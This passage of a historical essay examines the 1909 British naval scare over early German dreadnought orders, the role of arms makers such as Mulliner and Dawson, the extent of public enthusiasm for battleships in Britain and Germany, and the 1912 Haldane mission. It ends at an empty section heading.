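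Epkenhans emphasises employment instead. In his account, the ministry acted on the imperial dockyard director's warning about the dismissals, and Schichau's dependence on naval work led to the misunderstanding in Britain. Both explanations can be true. A yard about to dismiss its workers will usually accept a low price, and Tirpitz himself told the deputies that Schichau had wanted to keep its men. He may have stressed the price because deputies would rather hear that he was saving money than that he was propping up a private company. Neither explanation involves a plan to finish the ships early.

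### What the Admiralty believed about German capacity

British officers had been worrying about German shipyards for several years. In September 1905 Captain Reginald Allenby, the naval attaché in Berlin, estimated that the four best private yards could begin five battleships at once and deliver ten within five years. His successor, Commander Philip Dumas, toured the yards in the summer of 1906 and thought they could complete nine of the largest battleships and three battle cruisers in two years and nine months. He also thought that if Germany wanted ships sooner, six yards could each build one 18,000-ton battleship in two years.

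The Admiralty was calm about these reports at first, because heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls. It needed to know how many guns and mountings Krupp could produce. Dumas visited the firm's works at Essen in September 1906 and saw rebuilding everywhere, although his hosts denied any special expansion. In August 1907 he learned that Krupp was putting up two workshops of 22,000 square metres each, solely for the German navy and Prussian orders.

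Mulliner learned of the same expansion in a different way. According to Grace's Guide's *Coventry Ordnance Co*, a page of industrial history, he and a partner had made scientific instruments and gunmakers' tools in Birmingham before they moved into ordnance during the South African War. When he later needed machinery for making naval mountings, he sent engineers to look for it in Germany, the United States and elsewhere. By his account in the newspaper report *Home News*, they found that German machine makers were already building the machines he wanted, and that each had orders at least ten times as large as his.

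In May 1906 Mulliner passed his warning to the Admiralty through a general at the War Office. The navy wanted confirmation from someone with less to gain, though it had known since 1905 that Krupp was extending its works. Mulliner added only details about lathes, cranes and roller paths, the circular tracks on which gun turrets turn. When he wrote again in July 1908, Captain Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, remarked that the letter merely confirmed other reports.

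Krupp's new workshops had an innocent explanation. Hansard records McKenna telling the Commons on 29 March 1909 that the firm had to expand to meet the 1908 amendment. He said that in the winter of 1907–08 the Admiralty had seen no sign that Germany meant to build ahead of its timetable. But in July 1908 Slade calculated that Germany could begin eight or nine battleships a year once the new plant was running, while the Admiralty put Britain's own limit at six. From then on, any hint that Germany was using this capacity would look serious.

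### How the news reached London

The first hint was a rumour, circulating in Berlin by late July 1908, that Germany would start a ship early. The American naval attaché put it in writing. Dumas, who was in his last week in the post, seems to have reported it in person when he saw Fisher on 4 August. He later said he had stressed that the Germans were starting two ships slightly early almost wholly for business reasons, so that the yards would not have to dismiss men.

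A letter from that month supports this recollection. On 14 August Fisher wrote to McKenna about a report that Germany would lay down an extra dreadnought because its dockyards were short of work. McKenna therefore had a harmless explanation for the early orders two months before they became public.

Dumas's successor, Captain Herbert Heath, left at once on a tour of German naval ports, perhaps with instructions to check the rumour. On 13 October the newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that the navy had already assigned two battleships of the 1909 programme. Heath confirmed the story and in November added that the yards were collecting material. In January he explained that the German navy could apparently carry unspent money over into the next year, so it did not have to wait for the Reichstag's vote. In March a German officer told him that private shipbuilders would probably prepare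 material even if they thought an order was only possible.

Schichau refused to let Heath in, so the Admiralty turned to Trevor Dawson of Vickers, who left for Germany in late February 1909. In Hamburg, Blohm & Voss admitted him to the commercial part of its yard, from which he could see the rest. He reported that the firm had laid down no warships beyond those the Admiralty already knew about. But the yard was rushing one ship, possibly to clear the slip, and its plating shop looked busier than its existing orders required.

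The Schichau yard at Danzig turned Dawson away too, so he walked out on the rough ice in front of it and looked from there. A small cruiser that the yard had only recently begun was already in the water. On the slip she had left, men were working on the keel of a large battleship that the German navy had not yet officially ordered.

Dawson also reported, in June 1909, that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of the year, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in twelve months. A large German producer had stopped exporting nickel, which added about another 700 tons to Germany's supply. The Admiralty concluded that Germany was making guns and armour "on a great scale". That was probably true, but Krupp would have needed a great deal of nickel anyway for the four ships a year that the 1908 amendment openly prescribed. The June figures also came too late to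 have caused the public scare, which began in March.

Some of the other evidence was weaker. In December 1908 a representative of Ehrhardt, a German competitor of Krupp, told the British military attaché in Constantinople that Krupp had bought far more machinery than the naval programme required, so that Germany could secretly prepare a fleet equal to Britain's. An Argentine commission touring shipyards with a view to placing orders had less reason to discredit Krupp. In early March 1909 the Admiralty learned from the commission that about a hundred large naval guns were nearing completion at Essen. The commission also said that one battleship was already four months into construction, a month before its official order.

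### Would ships begun early be finished early?

The reports were right that German yards had started early. The Admiralty went wrong in assuming that the ships would therefore be ready early.

British experience encouraged this assumption. HMS Dreadnought had entered service only 17 months after the first order for her materials. McKenna told the Commons that this speed had required overtime and special efforts in every branch, and that the Admiralty had ordered her gun mountings about six months before anything else (Hansard). A navy could surprise its rival by copying this method, and Krupp's new workshops seemed to give Germany the means to do so.

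In July 1908 Slade thought German yards needed two and a half to three years to build a battleship. In October he reasoned that if they started six months before the financial year, Germany might complete its ships in "little more than two years". German yards actually took 36 to 40 months. A ship begun in November 1908 would have been ready in November 1910 if built in two years, but between November 1911 and March 1912 at the actual German rate. The Oldenburg and the Goeben, both built at a leisurely pace, were ready even later.

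The Admiralty overlooked the late armour deliveries, design changes and slow inspections that delayed German ships. An attaché on a guided tour of a workshop could not see that armour plate had failed to arrive. Seligmann finds little awareness of these problems in the surviving British intelligence papers.

The frightening forecasts depended on this mistake. They rose in steps of four, the number of capital ships Germany was then beginning each year. Germany had five dreadnoughts built or building in early 1908, and the programmes of 1908–09 and 1909–10 would bring it to 13, the total the Admiralty had expected for spring 1912. A total of 17 required the 1910–11 ships to be ready by then as well, and 21 required those of 1911–12 too. If Germany had ordered the 1910–11 ships early too, in November 1909, the yards would have had 29 months to finish them by April 1912, at least seven months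 less than they needed.

Before the 1909–10 estimates, Britain had twelve dreadnoughts built or on order. The table compares the totals Britain could expect in spring 1912 with the three German forecasts. Seligmann's figure of 18 British ships corresponds to a programme of six new ships.

| New British ships in 1909–10 | British total | If Germany had 13 | If Germany had 17 | If Germany had 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
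| 4 | 16 | 3 ahead | 1 behind | 5 behind |
| 6 | 18 | 5 ahead | 1 ahead | 3 behind |
| 8 | 20 | 7 ahead | 3 ahead | 1 behind |

Germany actually had about ten. Seligmann gives ten for the spring of 1912, while Arming All Sides gives nine for March. Tirpitz expected the Oldenburg and the Goeben in April, so the two counts may use different dates. Even a British programme of four would have given Britain a lead of six over ten German ships, if British yards had kept to schedule.

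### The fight in the Cabinet

McKenna was an unlikely supporter of a large programme. He had argued for economy at the Treasury, and Herbert Asquith, prime minister from 1908, had made him First Lord largely to question the admirals' requests. Fisher boasted in a letter that McKenna was ready to take back all his earlier arguments and support a big programme for 1909.

Seligmann takes this change of mind as a sign that the intelligence convinced McKenna. But Fisher wrote that letter on 5 May 1908, almost three months before anyone reported an early German start. McKenna must already have had other reasons for wanting more ships, and the 1908 amendment was an obvious one. The secret reports can better explain why he asked for six ships, then eight, and was willing to risk his career over them.

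The Sea Lords backed him by threatening to resign and, on 15 January 1909, by signing a statement that the German acceleration was real. Four days later one of them, Sir Alfred Winsloe, explained their reasons in a private letter to a former colleague. He wrote that the German government was lending contractors money to advance the ships and had placed the orders four months early. He expected Germany to have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912, or 21 if it did the same again the next year.

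Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Churchill, the President of the Board of Trade, thought four ships would be enough. Lloyd George called the reports "contractors' gossip". Churchill did not believe that Germany was secretly building more than its laws allowed, and he thought that Britain's many older battleships provided a safe margin. Since the Admiralty did not plan to lay down the fifth and sixth ships until March 1910, the last month of the financial year, he also thought the government could just as well consider them with the next year's programme.

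The estimates of March 1909 provided money to begin four ships and mentioned four more in a footnote, without funding them. Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024), in *Surpassing the German Challenge*, call this a "face-saving formula". The economists could say that they had agreed to only four ships, while the Admiralty had the prospect of more than its original six. The arrangement caused no delay either, since McKenna told the Commons that the second four did not need to be ordered before July to be ready by March 1912. Churchill later joked that the Admiralty had asked for six, the economists had offered four, and they had compromised on eight.

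### "We want eight and we won't wait"

McKenna presented the estimates on 16 March. The Spectator (1909) called the debate one of the most memorable for years, but found the government's forecasts of German strength "so confused and so tentative" that it declined to discuss them. Balfour, for the opposition, gave more alarming figures. He calculated that Germany might have 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's ten in December 1910, and that Germany could have 17 by July 1911. The second date was nine months earlier than in the Admiralty's own alarming forecast. According to The Spectator, McKenna interrupted to say that he did not believe in this second possibility. Balfour answered that he understood Germany had laid down the additional ships in November.

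McKenna also told Balfour that he believed Germany was collecting material for only two of the four ships it was thinking of hastening. The New Zealand newspaper the Press reported this in *Naval Rivalry* (1909), and it agrees with what Tirpitz admitted two weeks later. Yet on 27 March The Spectator still summarised McKenna's case as a claim that Germany had ordered four ships early and already laid the keel of one. Someone who listened carefully to the debate might have been less worried than the newspapers were.

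According to *The Call for Ships*, a press cable of 18 March, Arthur Lee told the Commons that the nation demanded eight dreadnoughts at once. His fellow Conservative George Wyndham put the demand into a slogan, "We want eight and we won't wait". The Navy League held an enthusiastic meeting for eight ships at a London theatre, according to the Taranaki Herald's *Eight Dreadnoughts Demanded* (1909). J. L. Garvin, the editor of the *Observer*, named Lloyd George and Churchill as the ministers who had cut Fisher's proposals. He wanted the House of Lords to reject the Budget and force an election if Asquith would not build the ships. Fisher was one of Garvin's contacts, as Cesario also notes, so Garvin probably knew more about the Cabinet's quarrel than most editors.

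The government also faced pressure in the opposite direction. Labour MPs agreed to vote against the Conservatives' motion of censure only if the Cabinet went no further than Asquith already had. The cable *How Many Ships?* reported that after the debate on that motion, *The Times* wanted eight ships as soon as possible, while the Liberal *Westminster Gazette* praised ministers for keeping to their estimates. The government kept to those estimates and left the second four ships in the footnote.

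The argument continued into May, when the *Pall Mall Gazette* claimed that Krupp had enough pits for testing gun mountings to equip six dreadnoughts a year, and was adding enough for eleven. The cable *The Krupp Yards* reported both this claim and the *Daily News*'s reply that sensible people had no intention of building against "phantom fleets or imaginary alliances".

On 26 July McKenna announced that Britain would build the second four. His speech, recorded in Hansard's *shipbuilding naval policy* (1909), relied heavily on news from other countries. Italy and Austria, both allies of Germany, had each declared a programme of four capital ships. Italy had already laid one down, and Austria was preparing large slips and a floating dock. He said Britain had begun eight capital ships in the past three years and Germany eleven. He saw no ground for alarm yet, but said Britain would lose its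 superiority in ten or fifteen years if this continued. Arming All Sides gives the vote that day as 290 to 98.

Lee called the decision better than nothing. It gave the campaigners their eight ships, but the government meant to lay the keels of four of them in April 1910, just after the financial year ended. Lee thought yards could lay them by November if the Admiralty ordered the ships at once. He also suspected that ministers might count the four ships as part of the next year's programme, or use the dreadnoughts the colonies had offered to pay for.

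The estimates mentioned eight ships before Wyndham coined his slogan, so the agitators did not supply the number. By 2 March Fisher was writing that Germany could have 21 dreadnoughts in April 1912 if it wanted them. But the agitation probably made it harder for the Cabinet to let the footnote lapse. It is difficult to say how much this mattered, because by July ministers also had Dawson's nickel figures and the Italian and Austrian programmes to consider.

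### Did an arms manufacturer start the scare?

Lloyd George's phrase about contractors endured. According to Seligmann, many historians have shared the view of the government's radical critics that the panic was fabricated to make Asquith order more battleships. A. J. A. Morris, who wrote a history of British scaremongering, was more cautious and thought the fears rested on "assumption and suspicion" rather than irrefutable evidence.

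Arming All Sides blames Mulliner. In its account, he needed work for an idle factory and warned of a secret German build-up for three years before he reached the prime minister. Asquith received him at Downing Street on 3 March 1909, and ten days later the government published estimates that were £2.8 million higher. Philip Snowden described the interview to the Commons in 1914 and was somewhat scornful of ministers who consulted "commercial travellers and touts".

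Mulliner had a commercial motive. In July 1909 an MP was still complaining that valuable plant at Coventry stood idle for lack of orders for heavy mountings (Hansard, 1909). Mulliner may have added to Asquith's anxiety, but he cannot have started the crisis, which was already well advanced by 3 March. The Sea Lords had threatened to resign nearly seven weeks before that date, and Vickers and Armstrong had been enlarging their mountings plant since February.

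Several other parts of the site's account do not survive comparison with the archives:

- It says that McKenna's information about secret building probably came from Mulliner. The Admiralty's papers point to Heath and Dawson, and Sir Vincent Baddeley, a senior official there, later named the attaché and Dawson as the most important sources.
- It has Mulliner giving his evidence in February 1909 to Sir Charles Ottley as director of naval intelligence, but Slade had taken over that post by October 1907.
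- It says Churchill admitted that the claims were entirely false. Churchill denied that there had been any secret German dreadnoughts. The claim that Germany had placed orders early was true, on Tirpitz's own admission.

The confusion goes back to Mulliner himself. From August 1909 he wrote angry letters to the newspapers, saying that the Admiralty had ignored his warnings for years. A correspondent in The Spectator's *Lord Cawdor and Mr. Mulliner's Charges* (1909) pointed out that he was confusing his own warnings with the government's case. He had warned from 1906 about how much Germany could build. The government argued in March 1909 that Germany had ordered ships ahead of time, which it said it had learned only in November 1908. The correspondent added that Germany still had no dreadnought fully ready for service, while Britain had seven in commission.

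By then Mulliner had lost his job. He claimed that the Admiralty had refused his firm contracts until his fellow directors asked him to resign. The Spectator's correspondent reports that the firm received a contract a few days after he left, which gives the claim some support. McKenna answered that Mulliner's departure was a matter between him and the directors, a reply that The Spectator (1910) plainly thought too short. McKenna had told the Commons in April that Coventry would soon get a trial order, according to Hansard (1909), so the Admiralty was not refusing to deal with the firm entirely. Lord Cawdor, a former Conservative First Lord, said that Mulliner deserved the Order of Merit, and Conservatives used his story in the January 1910 election.

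Dawson fits the case made by critics of the arms trade better than Mulliner does, though they have paid him less attention. Dawson's firm, Vickers, was one of only two that had ever supplied 12-inch mountings, so it was likely to profit from any increase in the number of battleships. The Admiralty wanted someone unprejudiced to confirm Mulliner's news but accepted Dawson's. Seligmann presumes that it trusted Dawson because he had been a naval officer, but he still had an interest in the matter. Seligmann and Epkenhans concede that Mulliner's part partly bears out Lloyd George's remark, and Dawson's surely does too.

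There is no sign, however, that Dawson made anything up. He reported from Hamburg that Blohm & Voss had laid down no extra warships, which would not have helped anyone trying to alarm ministers. His observations from the ice at Danzig agree with Tirpitz's statement a month later. The Admiralty had also heard of the early orders months before it sent Dawson, from its attaché and a Berlin newspaper.

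### Did the Admiralty believe its own figures?

The naval historian Nicholas Lambert has suggested that the Admiralty was less worried about Germany than it appeared to be, and that it "exploited public perceptions of a challenge for political and budgetary advantage". He was writing about the pre-war period as a whole, but if he is right, the scare of 1909 looks like an obvious example.

Seligmann answers that the people in charge said the same things in private. Winsloe had no reason to deceive an old colleague. In January 1913, long after the scare had died down, naval intelligence still stated in an internal handbook that the German navy had conditionally allotted the Oldenburg and the Goeben in the autumn of 1908. Fisher's sincerity is harder to judge because he changed his arguments to suit the occasion. But he had accepted economies in earlier years, and in 1909 he fought for six and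 then eight ships even though this was bound to lose him friends in the Cabinet.

In another article, Seligmann objects to how revisionist historians handle the evidence from Fisher's time. They argue that the navy hid its real policies behind a smoke screen and destroyed the documents that would have revealed them. This argument lets them dismiss papers that contradict their view and excuse the lack of papers that support it. His objection is reasonable, and his evidence is very strong on the narrow question of whether the Admiralty invented the early German orders.

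He is less convincing on why the Admiralty read the orders in the worst possible way. He accepts that its leaders may have seen what they already believed about Germany, but thinks they were more likely being prudent. Tirpitz had done something he had always denied doing, so they no longer trusted his word about completion dates. Fisher told one of the king's secretaries, "we must have a large margin against lying!" A Foreign Office clerk, Gerald Spicer, wrote a year later that what mattered was what the Germans could do when the need arose, whatever they said they intended.

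That is a reasonable way to plan a navy, but McKenna went further in public. On 26 July 1909 he told the Commons that Germany had admitted laying down one ship early. He said the only possible explanation was that the German government wanted her finished as soon as possible. Fisher had given him another explanation eleven months earlier, when he wrote that the German dockyards were short of work, and Tirpitz had since said much the same in the Reichstag. McKenna may honestly have stopped believing that explanation. But he did not tell MPs, who had to vote on four more battleships, that the Admiralty's own first report had described an attempt to avoid layoffs.

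## How deep was public enthusiasm for battleships?

The demand for eight dreadnoughts in March 1909 came from editors, Conservative MPs and the Navy League, all of whom claimed to speak for the nation. It is harder to establish how much of the nation agreed. Crowds, membership lists, election results and quarrels over taxes are separate pieces of evidence. The crowd at a launch could include people who did not want more battleships, and membership lists leave out supporters who never joined a league. Voters and taxpayers also had to weigh the navy against other concerns, such as pensions or the price of bread.

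### Ships as public theatre

About 60,000 people watched King Edward VII launch HMS Dreadnought in February 1906, according to *The Story Of The HMS Dreadnought* (2025), a popular account from All That's Interesting.

Rüger (2009), in *The Great Naval Game*, argues that Britain and Germany both staged the navy as public theatre. Launches and fleet reviews became more frequent, elaborate and expensive than at any time since the late eighteenth century, and hundreds of thousands of people regularly attended. The organisers wanted to bring monarch, nation and empire together in a single display for audiences at home and to advertise a claim to the sea to audiences abroad. Each country's ceremonies influenced the other's.

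Rüger doubts the view, held by many historians, that these events were a modern version of Rome's bread and circuses, which governments used to manipulate the masses. Drawing on private diaries and undercover police reports as well as official papers, he finds that the public helped to shape the events. Popular newspapers and the cinema carried them to millions, often in ways the authorities could not control. His argument is a good reason not to take cheering crowds as proof that official propaganda had worked. The crowds don't prove that people wanted more ships either, because a launch was also a free day out.

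### How a battleship conferred rank

A battleship could raise a country's standing even if it never fought. Few countries could afford one, so owning several showed that a state was rich and technically advanced. Anyone could count them, and unlike fortresses, they could visit foreign ports. Because standing is relative, one country's new ships also made its rivals look weaker, even if none of them expected a war.

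In Germany, the navy also served as a national symbol. The army still had strong regional traditions, and Prussian landowning families dominated its officer corps. The navy was newer, and *The Nationalist Fleet* (Park, 2015) describes it as a German rather than Prussian institution, with more room for middle-class officers. Someone from Hamburg or Bavaria could regard a battleship as belonging to the whole country.

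Rüger finds the symbolic side of the rivalry especially clear after 1909, when Britain had effectively won the race but both countries kept celebrating their fleets. This suggests that the ships kept their symbolic value after the German fleet had lost much of its strategic promise. Germany did not necessarily order the later ships for show, since the Naval Laws already prescribed most of them. Prestige helps explain why Germany wanted to be a leading naval power, but not why it needed 41 battleships rather than 38.

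### Trafalgar Day

The British Navy League staged its own spectacle. On 21 October 1895, at the suggestion of the journalist Arnold White, it laid a wreath at Nelson's Column in London to mark the anniversary of Trafalgar, Nelson's 1805 victory over the French and Spanish fleets. White later explained that a cause could win popular support by "linking a great idea to a great personality".

*Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* describes how quickly the event grew. In 1895 the decorations were meagre and the crowds thin, but some observers estimated that more than half a million people saw the column the following year. Hawkers sold them biographies of Nelson, buttons and handkerchiefs. In 1899 the League used about 14.5 tons of laurel. At the centenary in 1905, as many as 100,000 people were in Trafalgar Square in the afternoon, and walking round the column took about an hour and twenty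 minutes.

The League's journal called most of the 1896 visitors "pilgrims, rather than mere spectators", though it admitted that many had simply come to look. Four years later the League claimed around 14,000 members, about one for every 36 people in that estimated crowd, so most visitors evidently felt no need to join.

People's opinions of Trafalgar Day were also a poor guide to their opinions of the navy. A peace group accused the Navy League of using the anniversary to promote armaments, and George Bernard Shaw suggested pulling down Nelson's Column. Arthur Conan Doyle also objected, because he thought it unchivalrous to exult over a beaten enemy, but he later joined the Imperial Maritime League, which wanted a larger navy than almost anyone else did. The Navy League itself had to be tactful, so from 1900 it laid a wreath for the French and Spanish dead, and in 1905 it toned down the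 patriotism to avoid offending France, by then a friendly power.

### The Navy League in Worcester

Joining the League took a little more commitment than visiting Trafalgar Square. *Empire, Community, and the Limits of 'Sea-Mindedness'* (Fleming, 2023) studies the branch at Worcester, a city 60 to 70 miles from the sea. The branch's records have not survived, so Fleming reconstructs its history from newspapers and the League's journal. These sources cover speakers and committees better than people who stayed at home, but they often openly reported poor attendance.

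When the League asked Worcester's chamber of commerce for help in January 1896, the members were cool, and one complained that he could not tell whether the League wanted more ships or more men. The city should have been receptive, since it was largely Anglican, had a large middle class and returned a Conservative at every general election in the period. Its manufacturers also increasingly depended on exports.

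The branch owed its start to one energetic clergyman, C. Poyntz Sanderson. In December 1896 he gave an illustrated lecture in a schoolroom and warned that Worcester was as exposed to invaders as in the past, and the audience sang "Rule Britannia". By July 1899 the branch had 150 members. Only 26 were full members; the other 124 were associates, who paid a reduced subscription meant to attract working-class and lower-middle-class people.

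After that the branch stopped growing. Sanderson thought the South African War had made the public more receptive, but membership slipped to 141 in 1900 before recovering slightly. The war drew attention to soldiers rather than sailors, and the Worcestershire Regiment had many men in southern Africa. Sanderson moved away in 1902, and in 1906 a small annual meeting decided that the branch should concentrate on schools. It had more success there. In 1905 over 1,000 local children had taken part in a Trafalgar Day event, but the education authority organised it, so the turnout is weak evidence of what the children or their parents thought.

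In the scare of 1909, members of the Birmingham branch passed a resolution for eight dreadnoughts, but Fleming finds no sign that the scare revived the city's interest in the League. Distance from the sea cannot be the main reason for the lack of interest, because the branch at nearby Cheltenham, also inland, grew from 75 members to 300 in the two years after it was founded in 1908. The Birmingham branch had 617 members in 1913, still a tiny share of a very large city's population.

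Fleming gives more weight to local circumstances. Worcester's patriots had other causes to choose from, including the Tariff Reform League and the National Service League. The first wanted import duties that favoured the Empire, and tariffs mattered directly to the city's glove and porcelain makers. The second wanted military training, and a shooting competition it helped to organise in September 1907 drew 500 competitors.

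There was hardly any local opposition to a strong navy, which may partly explain the League's low membership. The historian Arthur Marder, whom Fleming quotes, thought the public already accepted the need for a powerful fleet and required "reminding" rather than conversion, which did not arouse mass enthusiasm. People who agreed with the League and saw both main parties promising to keep the navy supreme had little reason to pay a subscription. Low membership is therefore good evidence that few people cared enough to campaign for a larger navy, but weak evidence that they wanted a smaller one.

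In Germany, August von Heeringen, the head of the News Office, made a similar distinction in a memorandum of September 1900, translated by German History in Documents and Images. He believed the navy had shown it could unite people, but he expected the German Navy League to remain unpopular with the wider public because it had started badly. The League later grew far larger than he expected, but most of its members belonged only through a club or other body, which often required even less personal commitment than an associate membership in Worcester.

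### Did German voters reward the fleet?

Heeringen thought the naval movement could have helped the government if an election had been held in 1900. The next election was in 1903, and the Social Democrats, the main opponents of the fleet, gained 900,000 votes. The table combines related parties from the official returns in German History in Documents and Images' *Elections to the Reichstag (1890–1912)*. Each entry gives the vote share, then the number of seats out of 397.

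| Party | 1898 | 1903 | 1907 | 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 27.2%, 56 | 31.7%, 81 | 29.0%, 43 | 34.8%, 110 |
| Centre | 18.8%, 102 | 19.7%, 100 | 19.4%, 105 | 16.4%, 91 |
| Conservatives and Reich Party | 15.5%, 79 | 13.5%, 75 | 13.6%, 84 | 12.2%, 57 |
| National Liberals | 12.5%, 46 | 13.8%, 51 | 14.5%, 54 | 13.6%, 45 |
| Left liberals | 11.1%, 49 | 9.2%, 36 | 11.0%, 49 | 12.3%, 42 |

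The election of 1907 is the strongest evidence that patriotic agitation could sway voters. August Keim's radicals in the Navy League campaigned against the Social Democrats and the Centre, and the Social Democrats lost nearly half their seats. Turnout rose from 76 to 85 per cent. The pro-government bloc of Conservatives, the Reich Party and both groups of liberals gained about 930,000 votes, an increase of 27 per cent.

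But the navy was not the main issue in the 1907 election. Lahmann explains in *The Emergence of a Pro-colonial German Reichstag 1907* that the government called the election after failing to get money to put down an uprising in South West Africa. Voters who responded to the government's appeal may have been thinking of soldiers in the colony rather than battleships in the North Sea.

The change in seats also exaggerates the change in opinion. The Social Democrats won about 250,000 more votes than in 1903, but the government's parties supported one another in run-off elections, and old constituency boundaries favoured the countryside. In the Reichstag that February, August Bebel claimed that his party and the Centre had outpolled the government's side by 1.25 million votes, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) reported. The margin in the official returns was smaller, at 0.8 to 1.0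 million, depending on whether one counts the small antisemitic parties with the government.

Keim's attack on the Centre failed, and the party gained about 300,000 votes and five seats. The attack also gave his opponents a grievance. The index in Reichstagsprotokolle, the published record of the debates, shows that one deputy raised Keim's electioneering in at least three sittings.

In 1912 the Social Democrats gained another million votes, for a total of 4.25 million, and became the largest party. By then Germany had been starting four capital ships a year for four years, and the Navy League had more members than ever, so neither the ships nor the propaganda had weakened the party's appeal. Not all of those votes were against the fleet, however. The argument over who should pay for it probably influenced more of the party's voters than opposition to the fleet itself.

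By 1909 the government needed large new revenues, partly because of the navy. Bülow, the chancellor, wanted to raise some of the money by extending the inheritance tax. The Conservatives had supported the fleet, but they joined the Centre in voting down the extension, which would have made their own voters help pay for it. The Reichstag then relied heavily on taxes on ordinary goods such as beer, spirits, tobacco and matches, and Bülow resigned. The Social Democrats could therefore tell workers that they were paying for warships while landowners protected their estates.

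### The British election of January 1910

British campaigners had some early success. Cesario notes that a Conservative who wanted more dreadnoughts won a by-election at Croydon, near London, soon after the government published the estimates of March 1909. But the seat was not a difficult one to win, since its last member had been H. O. Arnold-Forster, the Unionist who had taken his worries about the navy to Stead in 1884.

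The Liberals lost their majority of 130 at the general election of January 1910 and finished sixty seats short of a majority, according to Pack's *Continuity and change in election campaigns* (2010). The Conservatives and their allies gained a net 116 seats. They won 46.7 per cent of the vote to the Liberals' 43.1 per cent, according to Wikipedia's *United Kingdom general election, January 1910*, but the Liberals won 274 seats to their 272 and stayed in office with the support of smaller parties.

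Asquith said on 17 January that the outcry about the navy had completely failed, according to a cable in Papers Past, a collection of New Zealand newspapers. Voting had started only two days earlier and went on into February, so this was partly a campaign boast. The final result doesn't prove him right or wrong, because the Conservatives had done so badly in 1906 that they were likely to win back many seats whatever the issue, and this election was also about the House of Lords, tariffs and Irish Home Rule.

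The results in individual ports are no clearer. UK Parliament's *January 1910 General Election* records that Southampton, a large commercial port, elected two Liberals, each by about a thousand votes. Portsmouth, the navy's main base, elected Lord Charles Beresford as a Conservative, but many Portsmouth voters depended on the navy for their wages, so that result is not a simple measure of patriotic feeling.

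The greatest difficulty in judging public enthusiasm is that neither main party offered voters a smaller navy, and a voter who wanted more dreadnoughts could support either. The New Zealand Times' *Election Battle* (1910) reported a speech in which Lord Lansdowne, the Conservative leader in the Lords, accused the Liberals of letting naval construction lapse. But Sir Edward Grey, the Liberal foreign secretary, promised eight new ships that year, according to a cable held by the National Library of New Zealand.

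The parties disagreed much more about who should pay. Lloyd George's Budget of 1909 had to cover both dreadnoughts and old-age pensions, and it raised taxes on high incomes, inheritances and land. The House of Lords rejected it, which brought on the election. Balfour promised an enormous increase in naval strength but said that the Budget would not pay even for a "starved" navy and that tariff reform was inevitable (Taranaki Daily News, 1910). His plan would have made consumers pay more for imported goods. Liberals defended free trade partly because it kept food cheap.

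A few navalists did offer to make sacrifices. Cesario describes how Leo Maxse, editor of the *National Review*, sent Lloyd George a cheque for £200 as his share of the cost of four more dreadnoughts. Lloyd George returned it, praising his good faith but not his "jumpy" patriotism. In a novel of the same year, James Blyth urged the nation to give up education, poor relief and old-age pensions, if necessary, for a navy that could "terrorise the world", but no party leader put that choice to the voters.

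Britain could raise the money. Its defence spending per head before 1914 was the highest of the great European powers, according to the International Churchill Society (2017). Voters accepted this spending in the sense that they kept electing governments that approved it, but most politicians who wanted more ships preferred to fund them with taxes that fell mainly on other politicians' supporters.

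### Public feeling and the number of ships

Public enthusiasm is a weak explanation for the number of battleships. The crowds at a launch had no view on whether Britain should order six ships or eight, and neither Britain nor Germany held an election in which the fleet was the main issue. Naval agitation may have changed some votes in the Croydon by-election and the German election of 1907, but nobody can separate its effect from that of party loyalty or the colonial war.

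Official publicity explains more, particularly how a general liking for the navy became demand for a particular programme. Cesario argues that the popular navalism of leagues, novels and fleet reviews rested on earlier cooperation between officers, journalists and politicians. Admiral Fisher, pleased with the scare of 1909, wrote that the public "wants pepper always to make them wake up". *The Times* remarked wearily that the public "always goes like this in March", when the estimates came out. Park, however, describes German propaganda as amplifying attitudes that people already held, and this fits the British evidence too. Hundreds of thousands of people went to see Nelson's Column in 1896, when the Navy League was less than two years old and had only a few branches.

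In Britain, public feeling mattered most as a loose limit on politicians who wanted to cut naval spending. The Liberals had come to power on the slogan "Peace, Retrenchment, and Reform", as Johnson recalls in *Peace and Retrenchment*, and they dropped a dreadnought in 1906 without much trouble because Britain's lead still looked safe. By 1909 it no longer did, and few voters were likely to thank a minister for saving money on a battleship if Germany then overtook Britain. Asquith assured the Commons that he would keep British supremacy "unassailable", but some Liberals with links to the Navy League still voted with the Conservatives on a motion for more ships. The motion failed, but it showed ministers that further cuts could divide their party.

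German politicians, at least on the left, had less to fear from opposing the fleet. The Social Democrats opposed it openly and won more than a third of the vote, but they held only 110 of the 397 seats in the new Reichstag. A few months after the election, the other parties passed the last amendment to the Naval Law, which added three battleships.

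## Did domestic interests prevent the naval race from being stopped?

While Tirpitz was preparing the 1912 amendment, the British war minister, Richard Haldane, came to Berlin to seek an agreement limiting the two fleets. His visit and the naval holiday that Churchill proposed soon afterwards are good tests of domestic influence, because a pause would have hurt the people who gained from building warships.

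Domestic interest groups can help start a naval race, speed it up, or make it hard to leave, and each of these takes a different amount of power. A shipyard may be too weak to get an extra battleship added to the programme but still able to make ministers hesitate before cancelling one, because cancellation would put workers in a particular town out of a job.

### The Haldane mission

Two businessmen arranged Haldane's visit. Albert Ballin ran the Hamburg-America shipping line and knew the Kaiser well, and Sir Ernest Cassel was a London banker and a friend of Churchill's. Cassel went to Berlin first. According to *An Abundantly Full Life* (Kircher, 2002), Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor since 1909, set out his government's naval policy in writing. Haldane followed in secret. *World War I Centennial* (Sass, 2012) dates his mission to 8–12 February.

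The encyclopedia article *Haldane Mission* explains that Britain wanted Germany to slow or pause its warship building and offered support elsewhere in return. Maurer (2014), a historian at the US Naval War College, writes that the Germans would limit their fleet only after reaching an understanding with Britain that improved Germany's strategic position. The obvious way to improve it was to loosen Britain's ties with France and Russia.

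The talks failed, and in March the German government went ahead with its amendment. According to Mental Floss, Tirpitz had wanted to begin three capital ships a year instead of two from 1912 to 1917, which would have added six ships. Bethmann Hollweg and the ambassador in London, Count Metternich, warned that this would push Germany towards war with Britain. The two civilians helped to bring about a compromise that added three ships instead.

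In his article for 1914-1918-online, Bönker thinks the talks could not have succeeded, because neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage. Britain was determined to keep its lead, Tirpitz was determined to get his ships, and the Kaiser sided with Tirpitz. This is enough to explain the failure without Krupp or the Navy League. Tirpitz did have a domestic motive, since he hoped the amendment would rally the conservative and middle-class parties behind the government and weaken the left.

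### Churchill's terms

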